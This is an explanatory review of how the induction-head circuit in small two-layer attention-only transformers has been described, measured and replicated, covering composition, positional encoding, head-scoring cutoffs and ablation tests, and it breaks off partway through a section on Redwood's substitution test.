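# Replications of the induction circuit in small two-layer attention-only transformers

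## What is an induction circuit, and what did the original study claim about it?

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in a transformer language model that together continue a repeated sequence. If token B came after token A earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of B the next time A appears. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a language model takes in and predicts one at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the circuit in a two-layer model without the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers have. The paper came from Anthropic, an AI company, and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a network computes from its weights, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled binary.

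The original study specifies which head writes what, which head reads it, and what the product of their weight matrices should look like, so anyone who trains a similar model can check each part of the description and find any that are wrong. Following those checks requires some vocabulary.

### The parts of an attention-only transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the final vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give the probabilities of the next token. An ordinary layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. An attention-only transformer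 has no MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues left them out partly because they had made little progress with them, and they called the omission a major weakness, since MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, given by the embedding matrix $W_E$, and every attention head adds its output to it. The stream is just the sum of these vectors and does no computation itself. In the 2021 models it typically had 768 dimensions while a single head worked with 64, so a head can write into a part of the space that most other heads do not read. This lets the vector at B's position hold separate records of B and of the token before B, which the whole circuit requires.

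An attention head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. A softmax over all positions up to and including $i$ turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, and the head then adds

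$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$.

The four matrices act only in two pairs. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, since the score equals $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes once it attends. For a head in the first layer, both can be read as tables with one row and one column per token. The table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ lists how strongly each current token attends to each other token. The table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ lists how attending to a given token changes the logit of every next token, where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the stream into logits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

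In a one-layer model, these tables and the direct path from embedding to logits describe the model completely. Elhage and colleagues describe such a model as a table of word pairs and a set of "skip-trigrams", rules such as raising the probability of "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared somewhere earlier. By the paper's measure, ten of the twelve heads were copying heads. A one-layer copying head attends back to tokens that, by the statistics of the training data, might plausibly follow the current token, and makes those tokens more likely. This copying is crude because it does not depend on what actually followed the current token the last time it appeared.

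### How heads in different layers combine

A second layer changes this because its heads read a stream that already contains the output of the first layer's heads. (Papers in this field usually count layers and heads from zero, so the first layer is layer 0 and head 1.8 is the ninth head of the second layer.) A layer 1 head can use a layer 0 head's output at three points.

In K-composition, the layer 1 head builds its keys from what the earlier head wrote, so a position can attract attention because of information from elsewhere, such as a neighbouring position. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output goes into the query, so where a position attends can depend on information gathered from other positions. Both change where the later head attends. V-composition leaves the attention pattern alone and changes what the later head copies from the position it attends to, which now includes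 information the earlier head moved there from a third position. Two heads joined by V-composition act as a single unit, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, and its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns.

With twelve heads in layer 0, the key and query of a layer 1 head are each a sum of thirteen parts, one directly from the embedding and one from each layer 0 head. So even in a model this small, the head's attention score expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term involves only the embeddings, twelve involve only K-composition, twelve involve only Q-composition, and 144 involve both. The original account of the induction circuit amounts to the claim that one of the twelve K-composition terms contributes most of the score.

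### The circuit at work on x A B y A

Given the five-token sequence x A B y A, an induction circuit predicts in two steps that B will follow the second A.

In layer 0, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about that token into the current position. At B, it attends to the first A and writes a trace of A into the stream. The stream at B then holds "B" from the embedding and "the token before this one was A" from the head. Likewise, the first A receives a trace of x, y receives a trace of B, and the second A receives a trace of y. The opening x has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself.

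In layer 1, the induction head computes its query at the second A from the token A itself. Its keys come from the output of the previous-token head, so the key at each position describes the preceding token. The query matches the key at B, because A is the token before B, and the head therefore attends to B. The query does not match the key at the first A, because that key describes x.

Suppose the matching key scores 6 and the other four positions score 0. The softmax gives the matching position an attention weight of $e^6/(e^6+4) = 403.4/407.4$, or about 0.99.

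| Position | Token | Trace left by the previous-token head | Score from the second A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | x | 0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | A | x | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 |
| 3 | y | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | A | y | 0 | 0.002 |

A score of 6 is plenty for five tokens but far too low for a long text. In a full context of 2,048 tokens, if the other 2,047 positions score zero, the same match would get only 0.16 of the attention. It would need a score of about 12.2 to reach 0.99. So the match has to be strong as well as correct for the circuit to be useful far into a document.

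With its attention on B, the induction head applies its OV circuit to the residual stream at that position. If the OV circuit copies, the entry for "attend to B, predict B" is large and positive. If that entry is 4, the head adds 0.99 × 4, or about 3.96, to B's logit, and B's odds against any token whose logit is unchanged rise by a factor of about 52. The identity of B therefore matters in this step, but hardly at all in the previous one, where the score depended on B's neighbour.

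In symbols, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is approximately $t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}$, where $t_i$ marks which token stands at position $i$ and

$$W = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E .$$

Read from right to left, the product embeds the earlier token, passes it through the previous-token head's OV circuit, and uses the induction head's QK circuit to compare the result with the embedding of the current token. This $W$ is the token-matching matrix, which again has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For the circuit to work, its entries should be high where the row and column are the same token. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so a model that has the circuit can apply it to pairs of tokens that never appeared next to each other in its training data.

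### Why one layer is not enough

In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at B depends only on B and its position, so it contains no information about the preceding token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a sequel by largely the same Anthropic team, explains that induction needs an attention score that depends on the token before the attended one, while a single head computes scores only from the attending and attended tokens. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly explains that B and the second A share no information until a first layer supplies it.

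*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a lower bound on the size of a one-layer transformer that can do the task. At every position, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if there was none. A one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of numerical precision can do this on sequences of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

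In the argument, Alice holds a string of $k$ bits, and Bob holds an index and wants to know the bit at that index. They form one sequence with Alice's bits in the even places. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before all the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task must output the bit Bob wants at that final question mark. In a one-layer model, the keys and values at Alice's positions do not depend on Bob's tokens, so Alice can compute her share of each head's softmax sums alone and send Bob the totals, which takes about $hmp$ bits. Bob then adds his share and gets the answer. Bob needs a message of at least $k$ bits to be able to recover any one of Alice's $k$ bits, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. This argument fails if a previous-token head comes before the layer, because each of Alice's positions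 would then depend on Bob's neighbouring token and she could no longer compute her sums alone.

The theorem is about growth, and it does not settle matters for a model of the size that Anthropic used. Twelve heads, 768 dimensions and, say, 16 bits of precision multiply to 147,456, comfortably more than a context of 2,048 tokens. For small models the better evidence comes from training. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Olsson and colleagues reported the same a few months later. They also ran an experiment that isolates the cause. They gave each head one extra trainable number, which blends the key at each position with the key at the position before:

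$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change acquired the ability that ordinary one-layer models lacked, a marked improvement in prediction late in the context, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training than before. Depth as such was evidently not what the one-layer models had been missing. They had no way to get the previous token into the key.

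### The 2021 model and the evidence from it

The models in the 2021 paper had zero, one or two layers, typically with twelve heads of 64 dimensions per layer, and a context of 2,048 tokens. They used a slightly unusual position scheme, adding sinusoidal position signals only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, not to the residual stream. A head can still attend to the previous token, because shifting a sinusoidal signal by one position is a rotation, which the QK circuit can learn to undo. It cannot copy a position from one place to another, because its values contain no position signals.

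That rules out another way of building an induction head. In GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI that does add positions to the stream, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that works by Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position to the second A. The induction head then moves that position forward by one in its query and attends there, which leads to the same prediction. A finding that induction heads use K-composition therefore partly reflects how the models studied encode position, and a replication that encodes position differently is testing a different question.

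Elhage and colleagues first measured how strongly heads composed across the layers of one two-layer model. For each pair of heads, one from each layer, they multiplied the relevant weight matrices, divided the norm of the product by the norms of the separate matrices, and subtracted the value expected from random matrices of the same shape. Most heads showed no substantial composition and looked like additional skip-trigram heads. The exception was one layer 0 head, which fed the keys of several layer 1 heads. It attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back.

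Next they looked at what those layer 1 heads did. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the heads often attended to earlier instances of the next token, for example within "Dursley" and "Potters", names that the tokenizer splits into pieces. They acknowledged that one famous paragraph is weak evidence, so they also tested the heads on a string of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help here, because no continuation is more plausible than another. The layer 1 heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current one. This is good evidence about the heads' behaviour, since few other rules would produce the pattern, but it does not show how the heads produce it.

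On the first pass through a random string, an induction head has no earlier match to attend to, but its attention weights must still sum to one. If all five scores in the example above were zero, the head would spread its attention evenly and add a mix of information from every token so far. The trained heads avoided this by attending to the first token, a special marker that opens every text. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream. The paper therefore displays attention weights multiplied by the size of the value vector, which makes attention to the first token fade from view. In plots of raw attention, induction heads appear to put much of their attention on that token.

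The original study then examined the weight matrices to connect them with the heads' behaviour. For each head, it summarised the eigenvalues of the token-matching matrix and of the OV circuit. The induction heads were at the extreme where both summaries were strongly positive, as the proposed mechanism requires. The study noted that this result might be circular, because the heads had been picked out for their K-composition in the first place. It argued, however, that a large composition score shows only that one head reads what another wrote. The score gives no reason to expect the product of the heads' matrices to favour matching tokens over mismatched ones, and still less to expect the OV circuits to copy.

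No single pair of heads had shown much V-composition, but many weak pairs might add up, so the researchers also removed all the virtual heads together and measured the loss, the model's average prediction error. They first ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern. In a second run, they forced the heads to use those patterns, saved each head's output, and replaced it in the stream with zeros, which left only the direct path from embedding to logits. In a third run, they inserted the saved outputs, which restored what each head contributes by itself. A further run of the same kind restored the virtual heads. The difference in loss between successive runs measures how much each group of terms reduces the loss, and the virtual heads had a "pretty small marginal effect". Among the individual heads, those in layer 1 mattered more than those in layer 0.

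The test behind this last result keeps the attention patterns frozen throughout, so it leaves every effect of K-composition and Q-composition in place. The previous-token head could therefore look dispensable by this measure even though, according to the paper, the induction heads rely on it totally to determine where to attend.

### Four claims to test

From this material come four claims that another researcher can check in another model.

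1. **Two roles.** A layer 0 head attends mainly to the previous token, and one or more layer 1 heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and make it more likely.
2. **One connection.** The only significant composition in the model is K-composition, and it runs from a single layer 0 head. (The authors later found a bug in the code behind the composition diagram, and the corrected diagram shows more composition than this.)
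3. **Matching.** The K-composition term in the induction head's QK circuit raises the attention score when the current token is identical to the token before the attended position.
4. **Copying.** The induction head's OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to.

These claims are not equally well supported. The random-token test directly addresses the first. The second says that other connections are absent, so it is the most vulnerable to a different measure or training run. The third and fourth rest on a summary of very large matrices, and the authors said they were not confident that it was the best one available.

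All four claims also rest on narrow evidence. The paper analysed one two-layer model in detail, and Olsson and colleagues later wrote that it had reverse-engineered only a single induction head, though they had reverse-engineered others by then. The paper says that small two-layer models seem "often (though not always)" to have this simple structure, and it presents K-composition with one previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head. Its authors had also seen two-layer models with a layer 0 head that attends further back, presumably so that an induction head could match on more than one preceding token. A replication that finds a more elaborate circuit therefore doesn't contradict the paper on this point, though it would contradict the stronger claim, which readers may take from the paper, that every small two-layer model contains the same two-head circuit.

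### The behavioural definition of 2022

The 2021 paper never said precisely what qualifies a head as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues conceded that they had been "a bit vague". They had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had used the name for heads in that cluster. This did little harm while they were studying one small model whose weights they could multiply out. But the sequel covered 34 models, some with billions of parameters, and argued that induction heads drive much of the ability of large language models to use their context. Reading a mechanism off the weights is far harder in models with MLP blocks, so they needed a definition they could apply by running a model and observing its heads.

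They defined an induction head as one that performs both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated itself. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. As in 2021, the tokens are random to exclude heads that copy likely words without using the earlier context.

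For prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, excluding very common and very rare ones, repeated the sequence four times after a start marker, and averaged the head's attention to the tokens an induction head would attend to. For copying, they converted the head's output on a string of 25 random tokens into logits, subtracted the mean, discarded the negative values, and computed how much of the remaining increase went to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They averaged both scores over ten examples. This behavioural measure of copying differs from the 2021 paper's eigenvalue-based copying score, although they found that the two correlate well in small attention-only models. Heads fall along a continuum on both measures, so researchers still have to choose a cutoff for what counts as an induction head.

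The published definition of prefix matching could mislead anyone who implements it literally. Since a correction in September 2022, it has described attention to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current token. In x A B y A, where the final A is the current token, those tokens are x and y, but the head should attend to B. The next sentence correctly describes the target as the token that induction would suggest comes next.

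Under the new definition, a head in GPT-2 that works by Q-composition is an induction head, and so is one that reads from a previous-token head. A high prefix-matching score in a newly trained model therefore supports the first of the four claims and, together with a high copying measure, gives some support to the fourth. The claims about wiring and the token-matching matrix need evidence from the weights or from experiments that interfere with the heads.

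## Who has rebuilt these models, and how independent are the replications?

Researchers have checked the 2021 account in three ways: analysing a small model that others had trained and released, training a new language model of the same design, and training a transformer on an artificial task that requires induction. These approaches support different claims, so simply counting them all as replications would overstate the evidence.

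A second researcher can re-analyse an open model by loading the same weights and applying another measure. This tests whether the first result depended on a bug or a lucky choice of prompt. But the weights come from one training run, so re-analysis alone can't establish the original claim, which is about what small two-layer models tend to learn across training runs.

Training a new language model directly tests whether the induction circuit forms again. The new model starts from different random weights and usually sees different text, so if the same kinds of heads appear, they are unlikely to be an accident. But it can't show whether the circuit depends on a design choice the two models share.

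Synthetic tasks let the researcher control the data and choose which predictions count toward the loss. The model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, for instance, has one head in each of its two layers. Its input is pairs of items and labels followed by a query item, and the loss depends only on the label it predicts for that query. An induction circuit in such a model shows that gradient descent can produce the circuit in two attention layers. It is much weaker evidence about training on ordinary text, where common word pairs and skip-trigrams compete for the same heads. In the two-layer models of *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), all the heads became duplicates when the loss ignored predictions on the random tokens. The number of induction heads in a synthetic model may therefore depend as much on the loss function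 as on the architecture.

### The open library and its models

Much of the re-analysis uses TransformerLens, an open-source Python library that Neel Nanda wrote (*Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*). Common transformer implementations make it easy to extract a model's weights but hard to extract its activations, the values it computes on a particular input. According to the opening comment of TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the library solves this by attaching a hook to every notable activation. A hook is a point in the computation where a user's function can read or replace a value.

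Caching uses the same access, and one command runs the model and returns both the logits and a copy of its internal activations. To repeat the random-token test from the 2021 paper, a reader needs only the layer 1 attention patterns from the cache. The reader can then use a hook to set a candidate head's output to zero, run the model again, and measure how much the loss on the repeated tokens rises. In 2021 the Anthropic team did this kind of work with an internal tool called Garcon.

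Nanda also trained twelve small models for the library, with one to four layers. At each depth, one is attention-only, one has ordinary MLP blocks, and one has MLP blocks with a different activation function. He trained them on about 22 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of them Python code. The two-layer attention-only model has a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Attn_Only_2L512W_C4_Code*, includes the initial weights, so a reader can check whether a head's high score came from training or was there from the start.

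Comparing results across replications requires knowing how each model was loaded. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda loads GPT-2 with several options that simplify the model's internals without changing its output. One of them folds the learned part of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer, into the neighbouring weight matrices. This can change the norm of a product of two matrices, so two people can load the same model and get different composition scores. Nanda also says openly that he put speed ahead of rigour in the notebook, looking for suggestive evidence of a circuit. Similar notebooks on the two-layer model can identify candidate heads quickly, but establishing how much of the behaviour those heads explain takes more work.

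Tutorials have made the circuit easier to check without adding evidence for it. The best known is *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough by Callum McDougall, with one diagram of the whole circuit that shows what each position holds after each layer. It also translates between the conventions of TransformerLens, which multiplies weight matrices on the right, and the 2021 paper, which multiplies them on the left. Mixing these up can easily produce a transposed and meaningless result. McDougall presents the walkthrough as a companion to other material and reports no new experiment.

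Tutorials can also spread mistakes. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a course chapter with a toy-model demonstration, repeats the faulty definition of prefix matching from the 2022 sequel. Its intuitive explanation also confuses the two heads, describing the previous-token head as the one that finds earlier occurrences of a token, which is the induction head's role. Someone who learned the circuit from this chapter would have to work out why real attention patterns didn't match the description.

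### The studies and their designs

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained its own two-layer attention-only models soon after the original paper. Adam Scherlis described the results in a comment published with the 2022 sequel. Two copies of a Redwood model are public, one on Nanda's account as *redwood-attn-only-2l* and one that Arthur Conmy uploaded as *redwood_attn_2l* (2023).

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues later trained a 3-million-parameter model on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reuses that model and adds three more with the same architecture but different initial weights and a different order of training data.

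In one of the synthetic studies, Aditya Singh and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. According to Demidov and Goswami, Singh's model receives characters paired with labels and must give the label for a final character.

| Study or model | Size | Heads per layer | Training data | Position scheme | Layer norm | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues (original) | width typically 768 | typically 12 | text | sinusoidal, queries and keys only | yes | one model analysed |
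| Redwood Research, Nanda's copy | 116 MB file | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Open two-layer model, Nanda | width 512 | unknown | web text and code | unknown | unknown | one released |
| Hoogland and colleagues; *Embryology of a Language Model* | 3 million parameters | 8 | subset of the Pile | unknown | yes | 4 |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | unknown | 1 | item–label pairs | unknown type | unknown | unknown |
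| Singh and colleagues, in Demidov and Goswami | unknown | unknown | Omniglot characters and labels | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* | unknown | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | synthetic induction task | additive, concatenated or none | yes | unknown |

Parameter counts exaggerate the differences between these models, because most of a small language model's parameters are in its embedding and unembedding matrices, which grow with the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 768, these matrices hold about 77 million parameters, while two layers of attention hold under 5 million. A smaller vocabulary therefore greatly reduces the total without changing the number or size of the attention heads.

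The last model in the table resembles GPT-2 and may contain MLP blocks, but it is included because its position scheme was varied, which matters below.

### How much the replications share

Nanda was involved in much of this work. He was a core contributor to the 2021 paper and analysed its toy models with Chris Olah, who led the project. He then wrote the library, trained the open models and put a copy of Redwood's model online. He also supervised *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, which studies one of his open models. The weights are public and anyone can rerun the analysis, so his involvement is no reason to distrust a particular result. But the replications can repeat the original study's untested assumptions about what to measure and how to build a small model.

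Shared software carries a similar risk, and the original paper contains an example. Its composition diagram was wrong because an Anthropic library reordered a product of matrices, a shortcut that preserves eigenvalues but not the norm needed for the diagram. Anyone who had used that library on the same weights would have produced the same wrong diagram. TransformerLens is separate code, so a composition score computed with it is an independent check on the Anthropic figure, but two groups that both use TransformerLens check each other less well.

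Redwood trained its own models, so they are independent of Anthropic's in the most important respect. The report on them is less independent, because it was one of two comments published with the 2022 sequel, both invited from outside researchers who were already studying induction heads. A failed attempt to find the circuit would probably not have been reported this way. The other comment, by Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the sequel's definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, so it provides no evidence about two-layer models. When Olah summarised the follow-up work in February 2023, he singled out Lawrence Chan and colleagues for characterising induction heads more rigorously. Their study used a stronger method, but they also worked at Redwood, so it does not add a replication from another laboratory.

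Hoogland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and *Embryology of a Language Model* all studied the same set of weights for the 3-million-parameter model, so the four papers should not be counted as independent replications. *Embryology of a Language Model* also took its list of previous-token and induction heads from Hoogland and colleagues, so it did not identify those heads independently. Its three additional training runs, however, could have contradicted the earlier work.

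The synthetic studies differ most from the original in method, and their researchers are mostly the least connected to it, though Ted Moskovitz, an Anthropic researcher, co-wrote the Omniglot study with Demidov and Goswami. The best independent evidence on language comes from two groups that trained their own models, Redwood's and Hoogland's.

### A shared way of encoding position

A transformer needs some signal of where each token stands, since attention on its own ignores order. GPT-2 has a vector $p_j$ for each position and adds it to the token embedding, so the residual stream carries it from then on. This is the "standard" option in TransformerLens. The "shortformer" option, named after the paper that proposed it, adds the vector only where a head computes its queries and keys:

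$$q_i = W_Q(x_i + p_i), \qquad k_j = W_K(x_j + p_j), \qquad v_j = W_V\,x_j .$$

The 2021 models used this scheme with sinusoidal vectors, so their heads could attend by position but not copy positional information. Several models from Hoogland's group use it too. Three configuration files from the account jqhoogland describe two-layer attention-only models: *H2-dh32 / model.yaml* (2024) has two heads per layer, *dm128 / model.yaml* (2024) has eight, and *H1-dh32 / model.yaml* (2024) has one. All three use TransformerLens and select the shortformer option. Nanda says he added the option mostly because it makes induction heads form more easily. He is not sure why, but suspects that standard embeddings give a model two ways to build an induction head, while the shortformer scheme gives it only one.

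The second way is the Q-composition circuit, with its arithmetic on positions, that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. In x A B y A, with positions numbered from 0, a layer 0 head copies the earlier A's position vector, $p_1$, to the final A, and the induction head's QK circuit rotates it forward by one step. If the vectors are sinusoidal and the earlier A stands at position $m$, the resulting score at position $j$ is proportional to

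$$\sum_{\omega} \cos\big(\omega\,(m+1-j)\big),$$

summed over the frequencies $\omega$ in the position vectors. Every cosine equals 1 when $j = m+1$, so the head attends to position 2, where B stands, and copies it. No previous-token head takes part.

A mixed version needs no rotation. One layer 0 head copies the earlier A's position to the final A, while a previous-token head copies the same position to B. The induction head then matches these positions instead of tokens.

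Both versions fail at the copying step under the shortformer scheme. When the layer 0 head attends from the final A to the earlier one, the value it reads contains only the token's identity. The head therefore writes "A" at a position that already holds A, which gives the induction head no information about where to attend.

For a two-layer shortformer model that has learned induction, K-composition with a previous-token head is therefore almost unavoidable. Finding it in a second such model confirms that the model learned induction, but adds little evidence that transformers in general tend to develop this wiring. Replications can still support the other claims, because the position scheme does not determine how many previous-token heads there are, how cleanly the token-matching matrix picks out identical tokens, or how well the induction head copies.

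Transformers might get around the block because they can derive position from the restriction that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly, the opening token gets a weight of one half at the second position, one third at the third, and so on, so the size of its contribution indicates the position. The docstring study found a layer 0 head that derives position from this restriction in a four-layer model. McDougall notes that a model could in principle use position derived this way to build a Q-composition induction head, though he knew of no case. The obvious construction would not fit into two layers, because it needs one layer to derive the position, another to copy it to the final A, and a third to use it.

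### Standard and rotary embeddings

Rotary embeddings, a popular alternative, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Elhage and colleagues point out that this keeps position out of the residual stream, as the 2021 scheme does. Rotary models therefore can't do position arithmetic either, so the relevant comparison is with standard positional embeddings.

Rotary models are also harder to compare with the 2021 results because their attention score has the form $x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$, where the rotation $R_{j-i}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. Each distance therefore has its own QK matrix and its own token-matching matrix. Elhage and colleagues preferred their own scheme partly because it avoids this problem.

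Models with position in the stream are the better test because they could use either algorithm. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* tried position vectors added to the embedding, position vectors concatenated to it, and no position vectors. It kept only runs with more than 95% accuracy on the induction task, and reported that all the heads in the first layer typically attend to the previous token. That can't be true of the models without position vectors, whose first layer can't tell which token came immediately before, so it presumably describes the other two settings, where heads could have copied positions. The pure Q-composition algorithm would need a first-layer head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, so these models seem to have used K-composition even though Q-composition was also available.

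*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* provides similar evidence. It follows the original 2017 transformer in adding position vectors to the embeddings, and the first layer of its model also attends to the previous token. However, that layer has only one head, so the model could not have learned the mixed version.

Both results come from synthetic tasks. The Anthropic team saw signs of Q-composition in a language model, GPT-2, but it is much deeper and has MLP blocks. A closer test would be to train two-layer attention-only language models on ordinary text, with standard embeddings and several seeds, then remove the previous-token signal from the induction heads' keys and, separately, the copied positions from their queries.

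## Do the two head roles reappear, and how much of the behaviour do they explain?

Both roles reappear in the two-layer language models that Redwood trained. It is less clear how much of the heads' work the simple description explains. Redwood's tests give figures from 28% to 99%, and much of that spread arises because the tests measure different things.

### Finding candidate heads

Researchers usually look for induction heads with some version of the 2021 paper's random-token test. Suppose a sequence of $N$ tokens appears twice. Its $k$-th token then stands at positions $k$ and $N+k$, and an induction head at $N+k$ should attend to position $k+1$. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), which used 1,000 common tokens, averages the attention that a head gives to these targets:

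$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\,k+1}.$$

As before, $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct position scores 1.

The previous-token score is the average of $A_{i,i-1}$. Olsson and colleagues computed it on ordinary text, where a head may attend to the previous token partly because of what that token is. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) computed it on random tokens, where position is the only useful cue.

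Classifying heads by these scores requires a cutoff. Fittschen and colleagues ran 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3 and as a previous-token head if it scored above 0.5. Both cutoffs are far above chance, which is 1/128, or about 0.008, on this probe. They are still conventions, and they were applied to a model that has twelve layers with MLP blocks. The choice of cutoff probably matters less in small models, where Olsson and colleagues found a sharper distribution of scores than in their full-size ones.

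A cutoff set for one probe also can't be applied to another without adjustment. Olsson and colleagues repeated their sequence four times and, by their description, averaged over every attention entry that points to a correct target. A token has one such target in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, which makes six entries. Attention weights sum to one at each position, so a perfect head's six entries add up to three, and their average is 0.5. The same head would score 1 on a sequence that appears twice. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead uses the largest value anywhere in the second copy, so a head can score well by attending to the right place once.

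When every sequence has the same length, a head that always attended exactly $N-1$ positions back would also get a perfect score without matching any tokens. Varying $N$ would expose such a head.

### What a high score does not prove

Prefix matching is only half of the definition of an induction head, since a head can attend to the right token and then fail to copy it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) was less successful at finding the training examples that promote an induction head when it used a prefix-matching score alone instead of a probe of the whole head.

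A head's induction score also doesn't show that the model depends on it. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to judge which of two images ranks higher, given examples in its context. They found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. For each second-layer head, they measured "induction strength", the attention to the correct example minus the average attention to the incorrect ones. They then removed these heads one at a time. Removing head 4, which had low induction strength, hurt performance most, while removing any other head made little difference.

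Despite that result, the induction heads did contribute, but they could compensate for one another's removal. When Geerts and colleagues removed all the second-layer heads except head 4 and one other, accuracy was higher the stronger the other head's induction was. Head 4 apparently had a different but necessary function, which the researchers describe as routing information.

The same problem appears in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measured how much better several models predict a random block the second time it appears. Removing the five top-scoring induction heads cut that gain by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model.

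Ablations can also mislead. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared a naive way of zeroing heads with a corrected one that intervenes before the output projection, the step that combines the results of a layer's heads. On an induction-style copying task, the two methods' estimates of head importance correlated at only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Huang also warns that accuracy near its ceiling can hide a drop in the model's confidence. Tests based on loss, including all of Redwood's below, avoid this second problem.

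Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from their small models but froze the attention patterns, so their main ablation results, like those of 2021, provide little evidence about previous-token heads. The test is fair for induction heads, whose output goes straight to the logits. They reported that removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which they measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

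Combining the two kinds of evidence works better. When Fittschen and colleagues zeroed both previous-token heads in one of their trained models and reran the random-token probe, the score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01. This links the two roles directly, but in a much deeper model than the two-layer ones discussed here.

### Redwood's replication

In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis writes that Redwood found induction heads "reliably appearing" in two-layer attention-only transformers. Previous-token heads were in layer 0 and induction heads in layer 1, "often one of each", and the heads attended as the 2021 paper had described.

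Real heads never follow the ideal pattern exactly, and a plot of attention can't show whether the deviations matter. Redwood measured this by substitution. For a single head, the test goes like this:

1. Run the intact model on text and record its loss, $L_0$.
2. Ablate the head and record the higher loss, $L_{\text{abl}}$.
3. Restore the head, but overwrite its attention with an idealised pattern. Its OV circuit stays as trained, so the head still decides what to write from each position. Record the loss, $L_{\text{sub}}$.
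4. Compute the share of the damage that the substitute repairs:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{sub}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_0}.$$

As a made-up example, suppose the loss is 3.00 in the intact model, 3.40 without the head and 3.14 with the substitute. The substitute then reverses 0.26 of the 0.40 increase, or 65%.

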